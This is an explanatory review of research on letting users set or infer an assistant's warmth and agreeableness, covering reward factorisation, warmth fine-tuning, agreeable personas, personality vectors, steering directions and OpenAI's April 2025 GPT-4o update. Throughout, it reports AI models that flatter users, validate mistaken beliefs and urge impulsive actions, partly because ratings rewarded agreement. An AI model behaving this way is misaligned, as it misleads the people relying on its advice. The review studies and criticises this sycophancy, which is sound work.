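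A user can reverse these settings quickly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that each change affected the replies at once. A new base style applies to existing conversations as well as new ones. But OpenAI warns that a saved memory can override a style or make it less noticeable. If ChatGPT has stored a note that the man likes encouragement, switching from Friendly to Candid may change less than he expects.

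The provider can also remove a setting or change what it means. TechRadar listed a Nerdy style that was no longer available by September 2026. The January update made the default personality more conversational, including for people who had never changed their settings. Choosing "more" warmth presumably means more than the default, so the meaning of that setting may change too.

### Fitting weights to a few choices

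Instead of asking for numbers, a system can show the user pairs of answers and look for the weights that best explain the choices. LoRe works this way, and so does PReF, short for Personalization via Reward Factorization, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced. Both methods assume that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards, so that only the weights differ from person to person. The probability that a user prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

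P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(Σᵢ μᵢ[rᵢ(x,y₁) − rᵢ(x,y₂)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sum inside the brackets is the difference between the two answers' weighted scores, and σ turns it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the system finds only μ, using logistic regression.

Suppose there are two base rewards, helpfulness and agreeableness, with weights 1 − a and a. Multiplying the earlier scores by ten gives the candid reply 9 for helpfulness and 2 for agreeableness, the softened reply 7 and 6, and the flattering reply 3 and 10. The man sees two pairs of replies and picks the softened reply both times, first over the candid one and then over the flattering one. The softened reply's weighted score minus the candid reply's is 6a − 2, and its weighted score minus the flattering reply's is 4 − 8a.

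| Weight a | Chance of picking softened over candid | Chance of picking softened over flattering | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 98% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 92% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 8% | 8% |

His choices are most probable when a is about 0.40, so the system records that weight. The softened reply then has the highest total, 6.6, compared with 6.2 for the candid reply and 5.8 for the flattering one. He reached the right reply with two clicks and didn't have to think about numbers.

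Two clicks are also very little evidence. If he had been feeling low and picked the flattering reply in the second pair, both choices would have favoured the more agreeable answer. The best-fitting weights would then be 1 for agreeableness and 0 for helpfulness.

The fitted weight also depends on the scale of the scores. With the original scores between 0 and 1, his first set of choices fits best at a weight of about 0.04, which selects the candid reply. Weights that sum to 1 can't magnify such small differences, so his choices are almost random under the model, and the probability of his two choices is about 27% at both 0.04 and 0.40. LoRe also uses non-negative weights that sum to 1, but it learns the base rewards from many users' choices, so their scale can be adjusted to a workable one during training.

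PReF lets the weights take any size or sign, so a user can count agreeableness against a reply. (Shenfeld and colleagues write these objective weights as λ, but they are not merging coefficients.) With only a few consistent choices to explain, the fit could keep improving as the weights grow, so PReF penalises large weights.

PReF also prioritizes showing pairs for which the user's choice is most uncertain under the current estimate. In tests with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

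Shenfeld and colleagues then tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's weights and, without telling the volunteers, used the last 15 to test those weights. People preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). So 15 choices evidently carry useful information about a person's taste. But the test measured only what people liked, so flattering answers could have done well.

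The PReF paper also compared inferred weights with users' written instructions. The instructions came from participants in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people around the world, who had described how a model should behave. Answers that followed these instructions beat generic ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat generic ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. This supports the view that people describe their tastes poorly, although language models, not the participants, judged the answers.

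Inferred weights can be hard to interpret because both methods can learn their base rewards from data without anyone naming them. PReF used GPT-4 to suggest labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", based on the answers that scored highest and lowest on each reward. A learned reward that mixed kindness with compliance might well be labelled "supportive", and a user who saw a high weight on it would not know whether the system had found a preference for kindness or for compliance.

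### Starting from other people's weights

One unusual click can affect a user's weights less if the system starts from a sensible guess. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Meta Reward Modeling in *One Adapts to Any*. The method learns a shared set of starting weights, then adjusts them for each person. During training, the algorithm splits a user's comparisons into two groups. It adjusts the starting weights in a few small steps to fit the first group, then tests the adjusted weights on the second. If they predict the second group badly, the algorithm changes both the shared starting weights and the base rewards so that the same few steps would have worked better. It repeats this for many users.

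In the houseplant example, suppose the starting weight on agreeableness is 0.30 and the system takes one step of size 0.02 in the direction that best improves the fit. The man's first set of choices moves the weight to 0.34. The set with the flattering click moves it to about 0.50, where the softened and flattering replies tie, instead of to 1.

The drawback is that users with unusual tastes start far from the weights that suit them. Training that minimises the average error would mostly neglect these users. Cai and colleagues therefore give more influence to users whose choices the adjusted weights predict badly, and report that their method adapts better and serves users more evenly than competing methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes another approach to sparse evidence and builds uncertainty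 into the factorised reward.

A provider can fit the same kind of model to ratings that people give in passing, or to signs such as whether they ask again or come back the next day. These data require no effort from the user, but their meaning is less clear. If the man gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply, he may have liked the praise, the joke in the second paragraph or the list of suppliers at the end. He may also not know that his rating affects his weights, whereas someone who compares two answers on a settings page knows what the choice is for.

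To undo an inferred weight, the provider has to delete the rating and refit the user's weights without it, which is easy for one user. If the user's choices also helped to train the base rewards that everyone shares, their influence on those rewards would remain until the next training run.

### Why accurate preferences may not change the replies

Even if the fitted weights predict the man's choices perfectly, the assistant must still write replies that match his preferences. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that how well a system predicts a user's choices is a poor guide to how well it writes such replies.

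In guided decoding, a personal reward model steers an ordinary language model as it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, adds a reward score to each one's log-probability, and continues with the token that has the highest total. A reward model usually learns from finished answers, but here it has to score unfinished ones. It may have to score "Your plan is lovely" before the language model has added either "and you should start today" or "but you will lose £3 on every box".

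Rezk and colleagues first checked whether reward models that predicted people's choices well also gave the preferred answers higher scores when combined with the language model in this way. On a dataset of summaries, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of methods was only 0.08 to 0.31, although LoRe did well on both measures. On PRISM, a single shared reward model predicted people's choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% to 74.3% for the personalised ones. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's published code did not reproduce its claimed advantage over a shared reward model.

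A direct test of the writing used researchers' abstracts and their original titles. Each system wrote a title from the abstract and was scored on how many words overlapped with the original. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, LoRe's reward model predicted preferences correctly 65.6% of the time and the shared reward model 85.0%, yet both led to an overlap score of 46.0. Writing without a reward model scored 45.5. The shared reward model gave higher scores to the titles it had guided than to the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so relying on its scores alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

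Showing the language model a few relevant examples from the user's past worked better, scoring 48.9, but only in the three- and seven-billion-parameter models, not in smaller ones. This method uses no weights. Its advantage for users is that examples are easier to inspect than a weight on an unnamed reward, but a record full of flattering replies would provide poor examples.

The title test is a limited test of personalization because, in each comparison used to train the reward models, the rejected title belonged to a different paper on a similar subject. A reward model could often pick the right title by checking which one fitted the abstract, without learning anything about the researcher's style, which may explain why the shared model did so well. Rezk and colleagues also did not test parameter merging or separate reinforcement learning for each user. PReF's 67% with real volunteers shows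 that personal rewards can improve answers in at least some settings.

Even an accurately inferred weight on agreeableness may not produce the intended amount of it. Merging models adds another source of error, because the best merging coefficients may differ from the objective weights.

### What people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on whether people like sycophantic advice. The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States, and two of them had appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

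In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own to GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's average answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

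| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Likely to use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, named source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. A system that inferred weights from ratings or return visits would therefore probably raise the weight on agreeableness.

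Tone had much less effect than agreement. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and personal and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how highly people rated the replies or whether they expected to return. The receptive rewrites that people preferred in Isley and colleagues' experiment engaged with the other person's view as well as adding a friendly tone.

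The comparison also exaggerates the choice that most users face. In the live chat, the alternative to the sycophantic model was a model instructed to disapprove, which people were unlikely to enjoy. None of the experiments offered anything like the softened reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right.

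### What people choose to keep

Rating one reply highly is different from choosing to get such replies every day. Cheng and colleagues assigned each participant a model, and nobody saw both versions or chose a setting. Participants also didn't seem to recognise the sycophancy. In the preprint, they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if people recognised the sycophancy.

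The man might therefore rate the flattering reply highest each evening and still choose Candid on the settings page. His weight on agreeableness would then be high if it were set from his ratings and low if it were set from his stated choice. But people also sometimes ask for blunt criticism and then resent it.

There appear to be no public figures on how many ChatGPT users pick each style or turn warmth up. The closest evidence is about GPT-4o, an older model that some users preferred for its conversational style and warmth. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them were deeply attached to it, and one wrote that GPT-4o was the only model whose "I love you" they could feel.

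The 0.1% figure doesn't measure what share of people want an agreeable assistant. GPT-4o differed from its successors in ability and safeguards as well as in manner, and the figure depends on who could still use it. Many people also stay with whatever model an app gives them. The users who objected seem to have had more influence than their numbers would suggest. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customise ChatGPT, and it now points to the controls for warmth and enthusiasm as part of the replacement for GPT-4o. To learn what people would choose, someone would have to offer them one model with a clearly labelled agreeableness control and record its setting a month later.

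## What happens when warmth or agreeableness counts for more

The weight on agreeableness changes an assistant's replies whether a user sets it or a system infers it from ratings. No published study appears to have measured how sycophancy in a merged model changes with that weight. The evidence comes from models that researchers or developers made warmer or more agreeable in other ways, through fine-tuning, an invented character in the prompt, or an extra reward in training.

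### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style and told it not to change the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. For every model except GPT-4o, they trained LoRA adapters, the kind of component that a system with user-set weights might merge.

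The models wrote free-text answers to questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and GPT-4o marked them. The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models or conditions.) A web page of the same name by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

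The researchers tested for sycophancy by adding a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." They also added statements that expressed an emotion, such as sadness, or described how the user saw the model. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
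|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only part of the 12.1-point gap is sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues compare it with a 6.8-point gap on questions with no belief or emotion attached, so more than half of it arises when the models have nothing to agree with. Warmth training seems to have made these models less accurate in general and also more likely to follow a mistaken user.

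If the man with the houseplant boxes writes that he is miserable at work and certain his plan will make money, his message combines a wrong belief with sadness. But the main tests used questions with a known right answer, and a business plan is less clear-cut. The researchers report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

### Warmth or fine-tuning?

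Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This is some evidence that the extra errors are related to warmth, and not just to the general damage that fine-tuning on almost anything can cause. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

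For their best control, they rewrote the replies in the same conversations to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, significantly so in 79% of them. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models. The GPT-4o comparison is the least controlled of the three because cold training was unstable at the learning rate used for warm training and needed a lower one.

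Asking for warmth in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning. Performance still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for Llama-70b when users stated wrong beliefs. If ChatGPT's warmth setting works through written instructions, this result is more relevant to it than the fine-tuning results.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison also needs a neutral baseline. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and used them to train three models of about eight billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy after this training, in percentage points, on three question sets that both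 studies used.

| Model | Misconceptions (neutral, warm) | General knowledge (neutral, warm) | Medicine (neutral, warm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9, −9 | −2, −6 | −2, −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9, −6 | −5, −9 | −3, −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3, −2 | −14, −5 | −10, −9 |

Scores fell by 6.3 points on average after neutral training and by 5.9 after warm training. In these models, fine-tuning itself caused the drop, and warmth did not add to it overall.

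Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues did not try cold training on a model as small as eight billion parameters, and any fine-tuning may harm small models more. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions. A model that only picks an option has little opportunity to start with sympathy and end up agreeing. General knowledge was the only one of the three sets with open-ended answers in both studies, and on that set warm training hurt performance more than neutral training in two of the three models.

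The sycophancy test can't establish whether warmth makes the models more sycophantic. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase.

A second experiment used a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. The other varied the tone by subject, with direct replies for mathematics, professional ones for medicine, warm ones for emotional support and firm ones for examples designed to elicit sycophancy. The all-warm version left accuracy on misconceptions within two points of the original, but it lowered honesty scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With varied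 tones, the models scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively.

This second set had no neutral version, so the declines can't all be attributed to warmth. But both versions used the same user prompts, and the one with warmth throughout did worse in all three models. The paper's title seems to fit the results on factual accuracy better than those on honesty under pressure.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment that comes closest, of all this work, to putting a high weight on agreeableness. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model mainly for empathy, with extra terms for response length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell, and resistance to sycophancy fell slightly. They trained the model only once and call the result preliminary.

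They also disagree with Ibrahim and colleagues about emotional users. When they attached sad, angry, happy or desperate statements to questions, honesty on MASK improved on average in all six model versions they tested, and sycophancy fell a little. One possible reason is that emotional messages make some models more careful and others more accommodating. The large effect of sadness in the earlier study may not hold for every model.

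### Agreeable characters

A developer can also make a model more agreeable without any training, by telling it to play an agreeable character. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 short character descriptions, or personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them all to each of 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

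Each model rated every character on 40 statements from a standard agreeableness questionnaire covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then played the character and replied to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement, often with a phrase like "Don't you agree?" A reply scored 1 if it agreed, 0.5 if it partly agreed and 0 if it disagreed.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user significantly more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B, but the results table lists 0.46 for that model and its largest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. These effect sizes measure the gap between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters in standard deviations, so they can be large even when the gap itself is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, an effect size of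 1.12 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1, by a rough calculation from the published spread of scores.

The comparison with an ordinary assistant is more surprising. This table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with agreement | Average agreement with a persona | Agreement without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
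| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Nine of the 13 models agreed with users less when playing a character than when acting as a plain assistant, and these are the same nine in which agreeableness predicted agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.3% of the characters agreed less than the plain assistant did. That must include nearly all the agreeable ones, so disagreeable characters don't fully account for the drop. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona anchors the model's behaviour. A character with a job and a history also has views of its own, which give the model a basis for disagreeing with the user.

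A slider that merges in an agreeable adapter would not supply such a character. The rise in agreement from the least to the most agreeable persona is therefore the more relevant finding, but not every model showed it. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, the link between a persona's agreeableness and the model's agreement was negative, although scores varied so little between characters that the practical difference is tiny.

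The scores may also mismeasure sycophancy. Shah and colleagues classified replies by matching keywords and patterns. They report checking the method against manual labels, but a friendly tone can still be misclassified as agreement. An agreeable character who writes "I completely understand, but I'd keep the job" is disagreeing, yet the reply might be counted as agreement because of its first half. The test also counts agreement with any opinion, even one that doesn't need correcting, so some of these replies were not sycophantic by stricter definitions.

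### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

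OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and says that their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 less than an honest one on the primary reward. With only that reward, training favours honesty. Now add a thumbs-up reward on which flattery scores 0.8 more, and weight the two at 0.7 and 0.3. The flattering reply comes out ahead, by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.03. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.)

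User-set weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the combined weight of the others. A user who moves a slider labeled only "agreeableness" from 0.1 to 0.4 also reduces the weight of everything else from 0.9 to 0.6, including whichever objectives were restraining flattery.

But the case doesn't isolate the effect of one weight, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also set the weights for all users, none of whom had asked for a more agreeable assistant. If the thumbs signal was to blame, the case shows how a developer can end up with such an assistant by learning from ratings. A system that infers each person's weights might produce one in a similar way.

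It also shows how easily testing can miss the resulting sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

### A vector for agreeableness

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) comes closest to an agreeableness slider built by parameter merging. The researchers fine-tuned separate models for the high and low ends of each "Big Five" personality trait, including agreeableness, using 10,000 example dialogues per model. The difference between a fine-tuned model's parameters and the starting model's is a personality vector, which task arithmetic can add to the starting model at a chosen strength α. An α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and higher values add more than the full difference. For each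 vector, the researchers made 20 versions with α from 0.1 to 2.0, interviewed them with a 44-item personality questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. Scores followed α closely, with correlations above 0.9. By scaling the high and low vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, they could move agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9.

Most of that range lies below the starting point, since the unmodified Llama model already scored 4.24. Ordinary assistant training seems to have left little room for agreeableness to increase, at least as this questionnaire measures it. A user who turns the control up might notice little difference in the model's manner, while the changes to its parameters keep growing.

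With the low-agreeableness vector at α = 2, the model generated "you're just a pawn in my game", which is hostile rather than what most people mean by blunt. A user who wanted frank criticism of the houseplant plan would get hostility instead, so an assistant with only an agreeableness control may need a separate objective for bluntness.

The vectors also overlap. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 among the ten vectors, where 0 would mean no shared direction. When they merged five traits at once by simple addition, the correlation between intended and measured agreeableness fell to 0.53. Dropping half of each vector's changes with DARE raised it to 0.64, but describing the traits in the prompt instead gave a correlation of 0.91.

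Subtraction worked worse. According to the paper, subtracting a low-trait vector raises the trait, but the published scores don't show this for any of the five traits. Subtracting the low-agreeableness vector lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 3.60. The models also began to insert disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, so the subtraction had evidently removed some general conversational habits. Subtracting a disagreeable model may therefore not produce a warm one.

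In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues tested whether the merged models still followed instructions and found that performance held steady as they scaled a single vector. They didn't report whether the more agreeable versions were more likely to endorse a user's mistake.

### Can warmth rise without agreement?

A user who wants a softer reply might get one without more agreement if tone and agreement are separate inside the model and only happen to move together. Some evidence supports this separation. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in activations that corresponded to three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user.

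The researchers used simple questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. A user might claim, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations for replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that didn't, which gave a direction, w. Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs should increase the behaviour, and subtracting it should reduce the behaviour.

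In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the model had separated them, and the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. They moved partly back together in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering the model along one of these directions mostly changed the behaviour it targeted. Averaged across layers, the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points, and changed the other behaviours by about one point at most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed one of the other behaviours by 7.9 points. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement still affected false agreement 4.5 times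 as much as any other behaviour.

A model can therefore be made to flatter more without agreeing more, at least in these tests. This is encouraging, but praise isn't the same as warmth, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test empathy or emotional validation. They also counted all strong praise of the user as sycophantic, whether or not the user had earned it.

Praise can also mislead without any agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise is for what a person produced, rather than for the person or their effort. If an assistant calls the houseplant plan brilliant and then correctly calculates the £3 loss, it hasn't agreed with a false claim, but it has still given the man a bad assessment of his plan.

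Later work casts doubt on how cleanly the directions separate. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was framed for an expert. Steering against this direction reduced agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 30% under the neutral prompt and by 3% under the casual one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models had no single direction that could control whether they gave in to pushback. It also discusses earlier work in which researchers could detect sycophancy across much of a network but could steer it only through a few components in the middle layers.

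An ordinary merging slider scales warmth and false agreement together, even if their directions are perfectly separate. Suppose that training an adapter on agreeable replies moves a model one unit towards warmth and half a unit towards false agreement. Merging the adapter at 60% strength then gives roughly 0.6 units of warmth and 0.3 of false agreement, which is the same ratio that the training data produced.

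The adapter's training data therefore matters a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for empathy, informal language and inclusive pronouns, but also for "validating language". They told GPT-4o to preserve the facts in each reply it rewrote, but compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. A model could reasonably learn from such examples that warm assistants validate people, and then validate a false belief. The result would still be relevant to real products, whose developers may use similar data, but the fault would lie in one particular way of training for warmth.

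Isley and colleagues' rewrites showed that a gentler tone need not change the verdict, but models that they only told to be more receptive also moved their verdicts towards the user. Unless someone deliberately keeps tone and verdict separate, making a model warmer seems to make it somewhat more agreeable too, by an amount that varies from one model to another.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

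Each of these studies either compares only a few versions of a model or measures something other than sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues saved their open models at eight stages of warmth training, but evaluated only the original and the version after two passes through the data. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tested system prompts with four increasing levels of warmth, but GPT-4o-mini remained at least 89% sycophantic under every prompt. Sun and colleagues made 20 models of increasing agreeableness, but didn't measure sycophancy in any of them.

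The missing experiment would measure sycophancy at many points along such a path. A researcher would train one adapter for accuracy and helpfulness and another for agreeableness, merge them in steps of 0.1 from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and put the same questions to all 11 models. Each question would be asked with no opinion from the user, with a correct one and with a mistaken one. The man's plan would appear with costs of £13 a box as well as £23, so that a model couldn't do well just by discouraging everyone.

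The main result would be how often a user's mistaken opinion turns a right answer into a wrong one, which separates sycophancy from ordinary errors. Human raters would also need to score warmth at every setting, because λ doesn't measure how the replies come across. If warmth levelled off at λ = 0.4 while sycophancy kept rising, users would gain nothing from a higher λ.

The experiment would need three controls. The first is an adapter trained on the same conversations in their original tone and merged at the same strengths, since Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that neutral training could do as much damage as warm training. The second is an agreeableness adapter trained only on pairs of replies that reach the same verdict in different tones. If sycophancy rose with the ordinary agreeableness adapter but not with the same-verdict one, the training data would be the cause. If it rose with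 both, warmth and agreement would be harder to separate than the work on internal directions suggests. The third is a few models trained on mixed rewards at the same weights, because merging may need a different weight to reach the same level of agreeableness.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its direction, and comparing only the two ends doesn't reveal the shape. A merged model might switch to flattery abruptly, as in the three-reply example with mixed rewards, or change at a steady rate. It might even do worst in the middle, where neither adapter was trained.

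These tests wouldn't be expensive. To detect a rise in sycophancy from 20% to 25% between two settings, you would need about 1,100 questions per setting by a conventional calculation, and fewer if every model answers the same ones. With 11 settings and three forms of each question, that makes about 36,000 answers for one pair of adapters, far fewer than the nearly 440,000 that Ibrahim and colleagues analysed. A rough version wouldn't need new training, because anyone with their warm adapters could scale them from 0 to 1 and repeat the tests.

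## Whether user control concentrates the risk

A curve of sycophancy against the agreeableness weight would show how sycophantic one assistant is at each setting. The risk to users as a whole also depends on how many people choose each setting, what they then ask, and who is harmed by bad advice. The worry that user control "concentrates" sycophancy combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that sycophancy would vary more from one user to another, that its harm would fall mainly on the people who chose it, and that responsibility for the harm would pass from the developer to them.

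### What concentration would look like

Suppose 100 people each send the same assistant 100 messages that contain a mistake. With one default for everyone, the assistant wrongly agrees 10% of the time, giving 1,000 bad replies. The developer then adds a control. Twenty people choose a more agreeable setting, 50 keep the default and 30 choose a blunter one. The table shows the result, with invented figures.

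| Setting | Users | Inappropriate agreement | Bad replies | Share of all bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 20 | 30% | 600 | 48% |
| Default | 50 | 10% | 500 | 40% |
| Blunter | 30 | 5% | 150 | 12% |
| Everyone | 100 | 12.5% | 1,250 | 100% |

The average rate of bad replies rises from 10% to 12.5%, and the 20 people with the agreeable setting now receive 48% of the bad replies instead of 20%. The control also helps the 30 people who chose bluntness, whose bad replies fall from 300 to 150.

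Sycophancy can become more concentrated even if the total stays the same. If the agreeable setting had a rate of 17.5%, the average would remain at 10%, but those 20 people would receive 35% of the bad replies. A developer who monitored only the average would see no change.

Counting bad replies doesn't measure harm, since some mistakes matter more than others. If mistakes in replies to the 20 people matter twice as much as mistakes in replies to everyone else, the 20 bear 65% of the harm. If they chose the setting for chatting about films, and mistakes in those replies matter half as much, they bear 32%.

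Real models also treat users differently under a shared default, contrary to the example's assumption. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages for synthetic users and labelled each by how open the user seemed to disagreement. Across 14 models with no personalisation, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% at medium openness and 14.0% when the user invited it. If the 20, 50 and 30 people in the example always wrote in these three ways, respectively, the 20 would receive 35% of the inappropriate agreement even without user control.

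### The case for concentration

The users who most need correction may choose weights that give them the least. For example, a man who is certain that his houseplant boxes will make money has little reason to want an assistant that keeps telling him he loses £3 on each one.

The evidence for this is incomplete. In the last experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When the researchers asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming version. Those people tended to say it understood them best, while people who picked the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. But the argument depends on whether the people who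 wanted affirmation had worse plans than the others, which the experiment didn't establish.

In the same researchers' other experiments, the effects of sycophantic AI were no stronger among people with more agreeable personalities, weaker social ties or more trust in AI. This suggests that the same amount of sycophancy affects different people to a similar extent. But these participants hadn't chosen their version, so the result doesn't rule out that vulnerable people would choose badly.

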